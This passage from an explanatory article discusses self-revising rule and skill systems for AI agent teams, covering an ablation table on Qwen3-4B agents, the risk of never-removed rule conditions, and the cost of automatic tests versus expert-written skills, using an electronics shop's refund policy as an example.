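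Hao, Cai and colleagues tested the system on teams of agents that all ran on Qwen3-4B, a small model. They switched off parts of it in two settings:

| Version | Planning puzzles | Programming |
|---|---|---|
| Full system | 29.2 | 81.4 |
| Without conditions when choosing and applying rules | 27.4 | 80.2 |
| Without tests of corrected rules | 26.3 | 79.5 |
| Without either | 25.4 | 78.8 |

Both parts seem to help, but the differences are small and are reported without margins of error. Allowing two rules per agent instead of one changed the planning score by about as much. The version without conditions also ignored which agent on the team a rule belonged to, so the conditions may not account for the whole difference.

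The system never removes a condition. If the model wrote "Avoid for electronics" instead of "Avoid for refurbished items", the refund rule would stop applying to nearly everything the shop sells, and later successes could not reverse the mistake.

### The cost of tests and experts

DiscernMem needs tasks that it can rerun and score automatically. A shop cannot pay the same customer twice to compare two rules, so it would have to simulate its order system. It would also have to define the right outcome for each request, which is simple for store credit but harder for a reply to an angry customer.

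If 2% of requests involve faulty refurbished goods, collecting ten test cases would take about 500 ordinary requests. Staff could invent cases instead, but only if they already know about the exception on page 31, and anyone who knows it well enough to write a test could also write the rule.

Having experts write skills also takes a lot of work. Li, Liu and colleagues received 400 proposed tasks with skills from 142 contributors, and only 87 passed every stage of review. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues argue that hiring a specialist to write a skill for every new kind of work is too slow and costly. Automatic revision can require a lot of computation, since Skill∞ reads an average of 8.7 million tokens to produce one skill, although most of that text is cached. A company with thousands of procedures may still have to rely on automatic revision for most of them. But the electronics shop has a single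 forty-page policy, and an employee who knows it could write both the rules and the test requests.
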